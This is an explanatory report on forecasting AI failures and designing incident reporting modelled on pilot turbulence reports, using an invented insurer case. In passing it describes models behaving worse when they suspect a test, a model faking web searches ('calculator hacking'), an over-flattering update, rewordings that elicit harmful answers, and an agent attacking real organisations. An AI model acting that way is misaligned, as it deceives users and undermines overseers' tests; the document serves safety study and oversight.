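Developers can forecast how often some known kinds of misbehaviour will occur, as long as people use the new model much as they used the old one. In OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. Forecasting where a model will fail is much harder, because no known measurement indicates where AI is likely to fail in the way the Richardson number indicates where air is likely to become turbulent. Forecasts are weakest for the deployments that developers cannot see.

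### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Before release, a developer might test a model on a million prompts, but users may then send it ten billion. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million would get it to comply with a dangerous request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the test would probably contain no such prompt, while users would send about a hundred.

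A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. When they asked each question 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

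Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that never appear in the test:

1. Collect test prompts, say 1,000, of the kind that people will send after release.
2. For each prompt, find the probability *p* that the model gives the harmful answer. Researchers can calculate this directly for one exact sentence, or generate many answers and count.
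3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high, which is about 1 in 1,000 for the top prompt and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
5. Draw the best straight line through the ten points and extend it. Its value at 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts.

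The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high values, which engineers also use to estimate rare floods. In an invented example with a line through just the first and tenth prompts, the forecast looks like this:

| Rarity of the prompt | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
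| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Written as powers of ten, the chances are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸. The exponent shrinks by a third at each step, so the points form a straight line on this scale. A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test would still learn that a large deployment was likely to produce some.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models. They used up to 1,000 prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous substances to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 prompts would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, which is respectable for probabilities this small, though it would be a large error for most purposes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However,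 the tests simulated deployment with a larger batch of prompts written by the same AI, so the results don't show how well the method predicts what real users will encounter.

### When future prompts differ from the sample

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of subjects, wordings and users. They say they did not study what happens when the mix changes, and they suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release.

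Even a fair sample can lack a rare kind of prompt that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A forecast based on such a test reflects only the ordinary prompts and is too low. The same thing happened with real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where the forecast for prompts marked as toxic underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested.

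Their remedy is to train the model until its failures are easier to forecast, an option turbulence forecasters don't have. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the models were small, and the training requires examples of the prompts the model will receive.

Unobserved deployment makes both problems worse. A developer that never receives a hospital's prompts cannot sample them for a test or check the forecast afterwards. Testing on similar prompts may not be enough, because Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases once the deployment is large enough. In the password game, the squared error more than quadrupled when the test included only the mildest kind of attack.

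### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A deployer could instead run software that flags any request unlike those the developer tested. The hospital's records would not have to leave the building, and staff could check the flagged cases more carefully. As with turbulence forecasts, most flags would probably be false alarms.

Deciding which prompts count as similar is a more serious difficulty. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword harmful questions without changing their meaning, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4, another small model, gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, but about one time in five for the worst of 25 rewordings. A detector that compared meanings would have treated the two versions as nearly the same, so a prompt's similarity to a tested one is weak evidence that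 it is safe.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk of prompts outside their sample, with good results. But they split the reworded questions at random, so versions of the same question could appear on both sides. Gökdeniz and Ülkü's turbulence study had a similar weakness.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI ran the nearest AI equivalent to the tests of Graphical Turbulence Guidance (GTG). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. They had the new model write the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, they applied the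 same grading to real conversations to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The median error across all its forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The researchers fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

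How impressive this is depends on the comparison. OpenAI's usual test consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of banned content whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, against 54% for the usual test. But a developer can also just assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one, much as a lazy weather forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be like today. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better than this overall:

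| GPT-5.4 misbehaviour | Kinds for which replay beat assuming no change |
|---|---|
| Frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
| Frequency changed by less | 3 of 9 |
| All kinds | 11 of 20 |

Replay did better where a warning would be most useful, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which row a behaviour will fall into.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that if the software had copied ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

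Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million of them has about a 10% chance of including a case. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. A hospital or law firm would probably fall into at least one of these groups. The good results therefore apply to the part of AI use that OpenAI could already see.

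Outsiders can do something similar with public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They could still tell about 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more. A hospital could replay its own records through a new model before adopting it, though it would need a grader that could recognise a missing allergy.

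Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code and other records, the imitation was chosen 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

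### Models that recognise a test

Replay also reduces the risk that a model will behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it, a risk that has no counterpart in turbulence forecasting. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations.

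*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models acted in safety tests and in similar real situations. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse when they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and false explanations of that purpose moved the rate in opposite directions.

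For these models, the tests overestimated how often failures occurred in real use. Overestimating failure is safer than underestimating it, but tests of a later model could underestimate it. Developers also can't correct for the gap without seeing how the model behaves in real use. A model's belief that it is being tested can cause failures too, as when Claude attacked real organisations while writing that nothing was real.

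Outsiders have begun to check developers' own tests. In November, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot at OpenAI's offices. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the aim as finding out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

### Forecasting from incident records

Epidemiologists, aviation researchers and cybersecurity specialists use past incidents to forecast new ones. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage and list finding early indicators of new kinds of failure as an unsolved problem.

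Forecasters have few records of AI failures to work from. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database, described in 3,805 reports. Foudad and colleagues had more than 200 times as many measurements of moderate or worse turbulence. The database also leaves out uses that went well, so if its entries doubled in a year, a forecaster could not tell whether models had become less reliable, more people had used them or more journalists had written about them.

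### Could GTG's method work without the physics?

Turbulence forecasters have an accepted theory of why air becomes rough and a very large set of measurements to test it against. AI developers have less of both. Extreme value theory is mathematically sound, but it can only help estimate how risky the worst prompt will be, not identify that prompt or explain why it is the worst. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is difficult to make the company's safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

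Still, GTG's weights come from pilots' reports, not from physics. In principle, an AI developer could combine several weak indicators in the same way, and there are some candidates:

| Possible indicator | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| No earlier model has managed the task | Most tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed during the Hugging Face attack were of this kind |
| A tool fails unexpectedly | Williams and colleagues say this often leads to misaligned behaviour |
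| The model misunderstands the purpose of a test | Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in models that most often stated the wrong purpose |
| Repeated tries occasionally produce a bad answer | Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on this |

This evidence is thin, and some of it comes from a single incident. Forecasters also have a physical reason to expect that a diagnostic that worked last winter will work next winter. GTG did about as well with fixed weights as with fresh ones, but weights for one AI model might be wrong for its successor, or even for the same model later in its deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system. An AI version of GTG would therefore need a steady supply of recent reports.

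The developer of a popular chatbot could feasibly collect 100 examples of a common failure. At the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, that would take about 284,000 replies. A single hospital might take years to produce that many replies, so hospitals would have to pool their reports.

The reports would also have to be right about which uses went well, and people may miss mistakes in fluent text. Suppose staff notice 90% of garbled summaries but only 10% of fluent summaries with something missing. If a developer set the weights from their reports, the system would be good at predicting garbled text but poor at predicting fluent omissions, which are more dangerous.

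## What would AI failure reporting modelled on pilot reports look like?

A reporting system modelled on pilot reports would let a company that runs into an AI failure warn others using the same model and tell the developer what to repair. It would need a short form, requests for more reports after a first warning, reports of no failure, a fast way to pass reports on, rules for when a warning expires and some automatic measurement. AI incident researchers have proposed several of these parts, but nobody has tested the whole system. The invented case below shows how the parts could fit together.

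### The first report

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to read each health claimant's email and attachments and draft a summary for the employee who decides the claim. On 2 March the developer replaces version 4.1 of the model with version 4.2. On 5 March an employee happens to notice that a summary leaves out a surgeon's report, which was in a 90-page attachment. The summary reads well, and nothing in it suggests that the agent never opened the file.

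The insurer's staff then run 30 old claims with attachments of more than 50 pages through the agent again. Version 4.2 skips the long attachment in nine of them. According to the insurer's records, version 4.1 opened all 30. The insurer sends this report to a coordinator, an organisation that collects such reports and passes them on:

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Version 4.2, running on the developer's servers |
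| Tools and permissions | Mailbox (read only), Reader 2 for documents (read only), claims system (drafts only) |
| Task | Summarising health claims |
| Time | Noticed on 5 March; probably began on 2 March (estimated) |
| Behaviour | Skips some attachments of more than 50 pages and writes a summary that looks complete |
| Severity | Failure: 9 of 30 long attachments skipped. Consequence: two claims wrongly refused, both since corrected |
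| Urgency | Urgent, because staff are unlikely to notice |

The model version, tools and task in an AI failure report serve the same purpose as the position, altitude and aircraft type in a pilot report. They help another company judge whether it is likely to have the same problem.

Existing forms for reporting AI flaws often don't ask for the details developers need to fix them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text. The forms had between 4 and about 20 required fields, and between 7 and 53 fields in total. The researchers' own system,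 also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in total.

Other researchers want much more information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to find the cause of an agent's failure. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what companies should record when someone attacks an agent. Sidhu and colleagues offer a template for a first report that the company can correct and extend later. The proposals differ largely because they have different purposes:

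| Proposal | Main purpose | Information wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Getting a flaw to everyone concerned | Six required fields, and more where relevant |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Recording an incident as the facts emerge | Model and version, dates, who suffered harm, what kind, and suspected causes |
| Ezell and colleagues | Finding the cause | Exact model and system version, settings, tools and their versions, and logs without private details |
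| Pustozerova and colleagues | Investigating attacks | All messages and reasoning, all data the agent read or changed, every use of a tool, and who passed the task to whom |

The last of these would take time to fill in. Ezell and colleagues sensibly suggest that the report stay fairly short and that the company keep fuller logs for investigators who ask for them. A customer that does not let the developer store its data would have to keep these logs itself.

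Two ideas from the longer lists would improve the short form and take little effort to add. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the tools an agent could use from those it did use. In the insurer's case, the failure was that the agent had a document reader and did not use it.

The form should not deter people from reporting. The NTSB tells pilots who are unsure of the format to report anyway, because whoever takes the report can ask for clarification. An AI coordinator would also need staff who can ask follow-up questions.

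### Severity without the aircraft

AI reports should describe a failure separately from its effects, because the same failure can be trivial in one organisation and dangerous in another. The eddy dissipation rate does much the same for turbulence, since it measures the state of the air and not the effect on the aircraft. Suppose an insurer, a bookseller and a hospital all use version 4.2, and it skips 30% of long attachments at all three. Staff notice 10% of the omissions at the insurer, none at the bookseller and 90% at the hospital.

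| | Long attachments a week | Skipped | Unnoticed | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 400 | 120 | 108 | A claim wrongly refused |
| Bookseller | 10 | 3 | 3 | A late order |
| Hospital | 100 | 30 | 3 | A missed allergy |

If the bookseller reported this as "minor", the hospital would have no reason to act. The 30% figure is useful to both because each can combine it with its own numbers. The insurer's report therefore gives the failure and its consequence separately.

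The official frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues compare focus on consequences. All of them cover physical, environmental and financial harm. The European Commission's form records the number of affected users, while the OECD's also covers groups such as children and businesses. Regulators can reasonably ask about these effects, but the answers resemble a pilot's report of how hard the aircraft shook.

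AI has no equivalent of the eddy dissipation rate, which measures turbulence that exists in the air whether or not an aircraft flies through it. The 30% comes from a particular model working with particular tools and documents, and could change if any of them changed.

A shared test would be the nearest substitute. The coordinator could write 100 artificial claims, each with one important fact deep in a long attachment. Every company could then report the share of these facts that its own agent missed. The results would be comparable, and artificial claims contain no private data. But the test would measure only this kind of failure, whereas one dissipation rate covers turbulence from any cause. The coordinator would also have to keep writing new claims, in case developers trained their models on the old ones, and make them realistic enough that a model would not treat them as a test.

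### Asking 40 other companies

One report might reflect a mistake in the insurer's own software, so the coordinator should ask for more reports after a first warning, as an air traffic controller would. It contacts 40 other companies that it knows use version 4.2 to read documents and asks them to check some long attachments, because a company that has noticed nothing may not have looked. Six confirm the failure, 25 send null reports and nine do not answer.

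The six confirmations show that the problem is not limited to the insurer's set-up. If all 31 answers are correct, between 6 and 15 of the 40 companies (15% to 37.5%) have the problem. This is a range only because nine companies did not answer.

Leaving out the nine companies that did not reply gives 6 out of 31, or 19%. That is a fair estimate for all 40 only if the nine resemble the rest, and they may not. A company where no one checks the agent's work might be unable to answer and also more likely to have the failure. Another might have found wrongly refused claims and be waiting for its lawyers before replying. But a company that never receives long attachments may have seen no reason to reply.

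*Missing data as data* illustrates the general point with a burglary survey. If 99% of a population answers and nobody reports a burglary, burglary is probably rare, but the same result from 10% is much weaker evidence. The coordinator has answers from 78% of the companies, which is good by the standards of pilot reporting but still leaves a lot of room for doubt.

The null reports are also useful for finding the cause. Suppose that all six companies that confirmed the failure use Reader 2, as the insurer does. Without null reports, the coordinator could not tell whether Reader 2 was involved or was just the most popular product. With them, it can compare:

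| Document reader | Confirmed | Null report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Any other | 0 | 23 |

From this, the developer knows to start by looking at the connection between the new model and Reader 2. Ezell and colleagues call the code that links a model to its tools "scaffolding", and give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding does not show it all the error messages.

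The coordinator should keep the seven reports of the failure separate but file them under one reference number. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an unsolved problem, since one flaw in many companies could count as one incident or many. Keeping the reports separate preserves details of the kind that controllers lose when they merge several pilots' reports into one.

As in aviation, a weakness of these requests is that nobody sends one until somebody has reported a problem. To find failures that no one has noticed, the coordinator could also ask a small random sample of companies to run a varied test each month. Companies would start to ignore the coordinator if it asked for too much work, so it would help to send requests about a reported problem only to companies with a matching version and similar tools.

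### What a clean record is worth

A null report that says only "no problems here" is hard to use. The coordinator also needs to know how many times the company checked. If an agent fails at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

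When *p* is small, the logarithm of the left side is about −*np*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A company with no failures in 3,000 independent runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, along with two questions: how thoroughly did the researchers look for side effects, and how many patients did they study and for how long? Both questions apply to AI. These four null reports might look equally reassuring at first:

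| What the company did | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| Checked 3,000 long attachments carefully | 1 in 1,000 |
| Checked 60 long attachments carefully | 1 in 20 |
| Had staff look over 3,000 long attachments, noticing one omission in ten | 1 in 100 |
| Ran the agent 40,000 times, never with a long attachment | No limit |

In the third row, staff would notice only one in ten failures, so the limit is ten times higher. The fourth company has by far the most experience with the agent but no evidence about this flaw.

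The runs also need to be independent. A company that runs the same 30 files 100 times each has 3,000 runs but has tested only 30 files. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the file, the limit is closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

The coordinator must also be careful when adding null reports together. Suppose the 25 companies checked 12,000 long attachments in total. The rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 4,000, but almost all of those checks involved document readers other than Reader 2. The two companies with Reader 2 checked only eight files. An agent that skips 30% of long attachments would still open all eight about 6% of the time, so these two companies may well have the flaw, and the coordinator should warn them too.

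AI deployers have an advantage over pilots because they can repeat a task thousands of times in an afternoon at little cost, while no pilot can fly the same path again in the same conditions.

### Warning others without helping attackers

A controller passes a pilot's report to other aircraft nearby. The coordinator of an AI reporting system would alert companies that use the same version of the AI with similar tools for the same kind of task, wherever they are. It could find them in its records and send an urgent message the same day, with a precaution they can take immediately.

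Warnings about AI rarely spread this way now. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors. With FLARE-AI, a researcher can send one report to many recipients, including developers, security agencies, databases and coordinating bodies. The software suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. A system modelled on pilot reports would also have to send reports to deployers.

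This creates a danger that aviation does not have. A dishonest customer who heard about the insurer's problem could exploit it, whereas nobody can use a turbulence report to make the air rougher. Someone with a serious illness might hide the diagnosis on page 70 of a long attachment, let the agent skip it, and later claim to have disclosed it.

The coordinator could release the information in stages. Its first message might tell companies to have a person open every attachment until further notice, without mentioning length. Once most companies had repaired the flaw, it would publish the details. However, if only 5% of attachments are long, checking all of them means opening 20 times as many files as checking only the long ones, and some companies would not bother. The coordinator would have to decide case by case how much to reveal at first, and it should set a deadline for publishing the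 rest so that the developer has no reason to delay the repair.

The coordinator's own records would be valuable to attackers too. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws could become a target, and FLARE-AI therefore keeps no copies of reports by default. A coordinator that compares confirmations with null reports has to keep some records, but it could reduce the risk by storing only the short form and leaving the detailed logs with each company.

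Pustozerova and colleagues describe subtler attacks. Someone might break into a company's agent just to force the company to reveal confidential information in its incident report. A competitor might submit false reports and compare them with the published totals. For instance, if the coordinator publishes figures only for groups of at least ten reports, a competitor could file nine false ones and learn about the tenth. The coordinator would need to verify reporters' identities, even if it kept them secret.

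### When a warning expires

Unlike a patch of turbulence, the insurer's flaw does not fade, because it is present wherever version 4.2 runs with the same connection to Reader 2. A warning about it should therefore last until companies install a version that fixes the problem, rather than expire after a set number of hours. The NTSB considers a pilot report filed after landing valuable if the time and place are accurate. An AI report filed months after the failure would be just as valuable if it gave the right version and that version was still in use.

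Null reports should also expire when the model changes. The insurer may have had a year of work from version 4.1 with no reported failures, but that record stopped being good evidence when the model changed on 2 March.

Companies that deploy an AI system may not know that it has changed, because developers sometimes adjust a system without giving it a new version number. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of changes to training, scaffolding and other components, and to show them to investigators. Deployers would need only a notice that something had changed, so that they could rerun a few test files.

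The best reason to expect more from AI reporting than turbulence reporting has achieved is that developers may be able to fix the failures they learn about. Forecasters cannot remove a jet stream, but a developer that learns about the Reader 2 problem can fix it for every customer on its servers with one update.

Suppose the developer releases version 4.3 on 12 March, and the insurer tests it on ten long attachments. If the old failure rate of 30% still applied, the agent would have less than a 3% chance of opening all ten, so ten clean runs are good evidence that the repair lowered the failure rate. The flaw could easily remain, however, because a failure rate as high as 26% would still be plausible. To show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the insurer and the other affected companies would need about 3,000 clean runs between them.

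A repair can also cause a new failure. Ezell and colleagues report that after OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it found that the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Companies should start counting clean runs again after every repair. People who have downloaded a model will keep the flaw until they replace their copy, so the coordinator might have to mark a warning as closed for customers on the developer's servers and open for everyone else.

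Frequent repairs also make it harder to learn from old reports. Most reports about version 4.2 will lose their value when people stop using it. Some lessons may last, such as a tendency for agents to mishandle long files after an update. But Pustozerova and colleagues list whether incidents generalise as an open research problem.

### Automatic counts

The most important difference between turbulence and AI failures is that pilots can feel turbulence, while people using an AI system may not notice when it fails. The insurer discovered its problem because one employee happened to know about a surgeon's report. If nobody had noticed the problem, nobody would have reported it, sent the request to the 40 companies or repaired it.

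A small program on the insurer's computers could detect this particular failure by counting the pages in each claim's attachments and the pages that the agent opened. Once a week it would send the two totals to the coordinator, without any names or medical details. A sudden fall after 2 March in the share of pages opened would have revealed the problem within days. In weeks when nothing changed, the totals would serve as an automatic null report.

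Now suppose that five of the nine companies that did not answer have agreed to share such totals. The totals fall sharply after the update at two of them and do not change at the other three. Leaving aside the two doubtful null reports, the number of affected companies among the 40 is now probably between 8 and 12, or 20% to 30%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the four companies that share nothing.

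Page counts will miss other failures. Ezell and colleagues distinguish errors of observation, in which an agent overlooks information, from errors of understanding, in which it has the information but misses its significance. An agent that skips the surgeon's report makes the first kind of error, which the page count can reveal. To catch an agent that opens all 90 pages but misreads the surgeon's conclusion, someone has to compare a random sample of summaries with the original documents. Fifty careful checks a week with no errors would put the error rate below about 6%. That would not rule out serious trouble, but it is much better than waiting for an employee to notice.

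Human reports remain important even where companies have invested heavily in monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Omissions in fluent AI output are probably harder for software to detect than most faults in a cloud service.

The technology for automatic monitoring is further along than the arrangements for using it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation. But the ratings assume that the deployer cooperates and do not cover models run on people's own hardware. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a developer's training runs does not.

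Weekly totals avoid most of that problem, but a total can still identify a company if few others are like it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend fixed categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. This can hide rare failures, as can the minimum group size in Anthropic's Clio. With a minimum of ten reports per category, the seven reports of skipped attachments would never appear. The coordinator should apply the minimum to its public statistics but not to its confidential warnings, which fits the researchers' suggestion of different levels of detail for different uses.

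### Who could pass on the warnings

The developer is the obvious candidate because it knows its customers, can reach them within minutes and can repair the flaw. But it may delay, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, and it cannot contact people who downloaded its model without leaving an address.

A regulator would have more authority but might receive fewer voluntary reports if it could also impose fines. Wei and Heim describe a more promising arrangement for American dams, where a database sends out incident notices in real time under guidelines that state, federal and industry engineers wrote together.

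Existing organisations could run parts of a reporting system. According to Longpre and colleagues, some, such as CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, have begun to include AI, but many AI researchers had not heard of them. The industry's proposed SAFE exchange could also relay warnings. Writing for CircleID, Accascina compares its industry-led structure with that of ICANN, the organisation that manages internet addresses. The US government set out plans for private management of the addresses in 1998, but Accascina thinks the arrangement did not gain international legitimacy until 2016. He wants public institutions such as the OECD to help design SAFE's categories and tests from the start.

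The best solution may be to send every report, including the insurer's, to both the developer and an independent coordinator at once. If the developer did not warn its customers within a day, the coordinator would. Pilot reports likewise go both to nearby crews and to a national system.

Companies that use downloaded models would have to register with the coordinator and list the versions and tools they use. A short registration would keep the effort low, as Matias and Zhang recommend. Companies would have a reason to register because they would receive warnings relevant to them.

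Some companies would probably take the warnings and never report anything. IATA deals with this by sharing its turbulence data with participating airlines. An AI coordinator could likewise give early access to full details only to companies that answer its requests or share automatic counts. It should still send the basic precaution to everyone, because the people whose claims or medical records an agent reads have no say in whether the company using the agent takes part.
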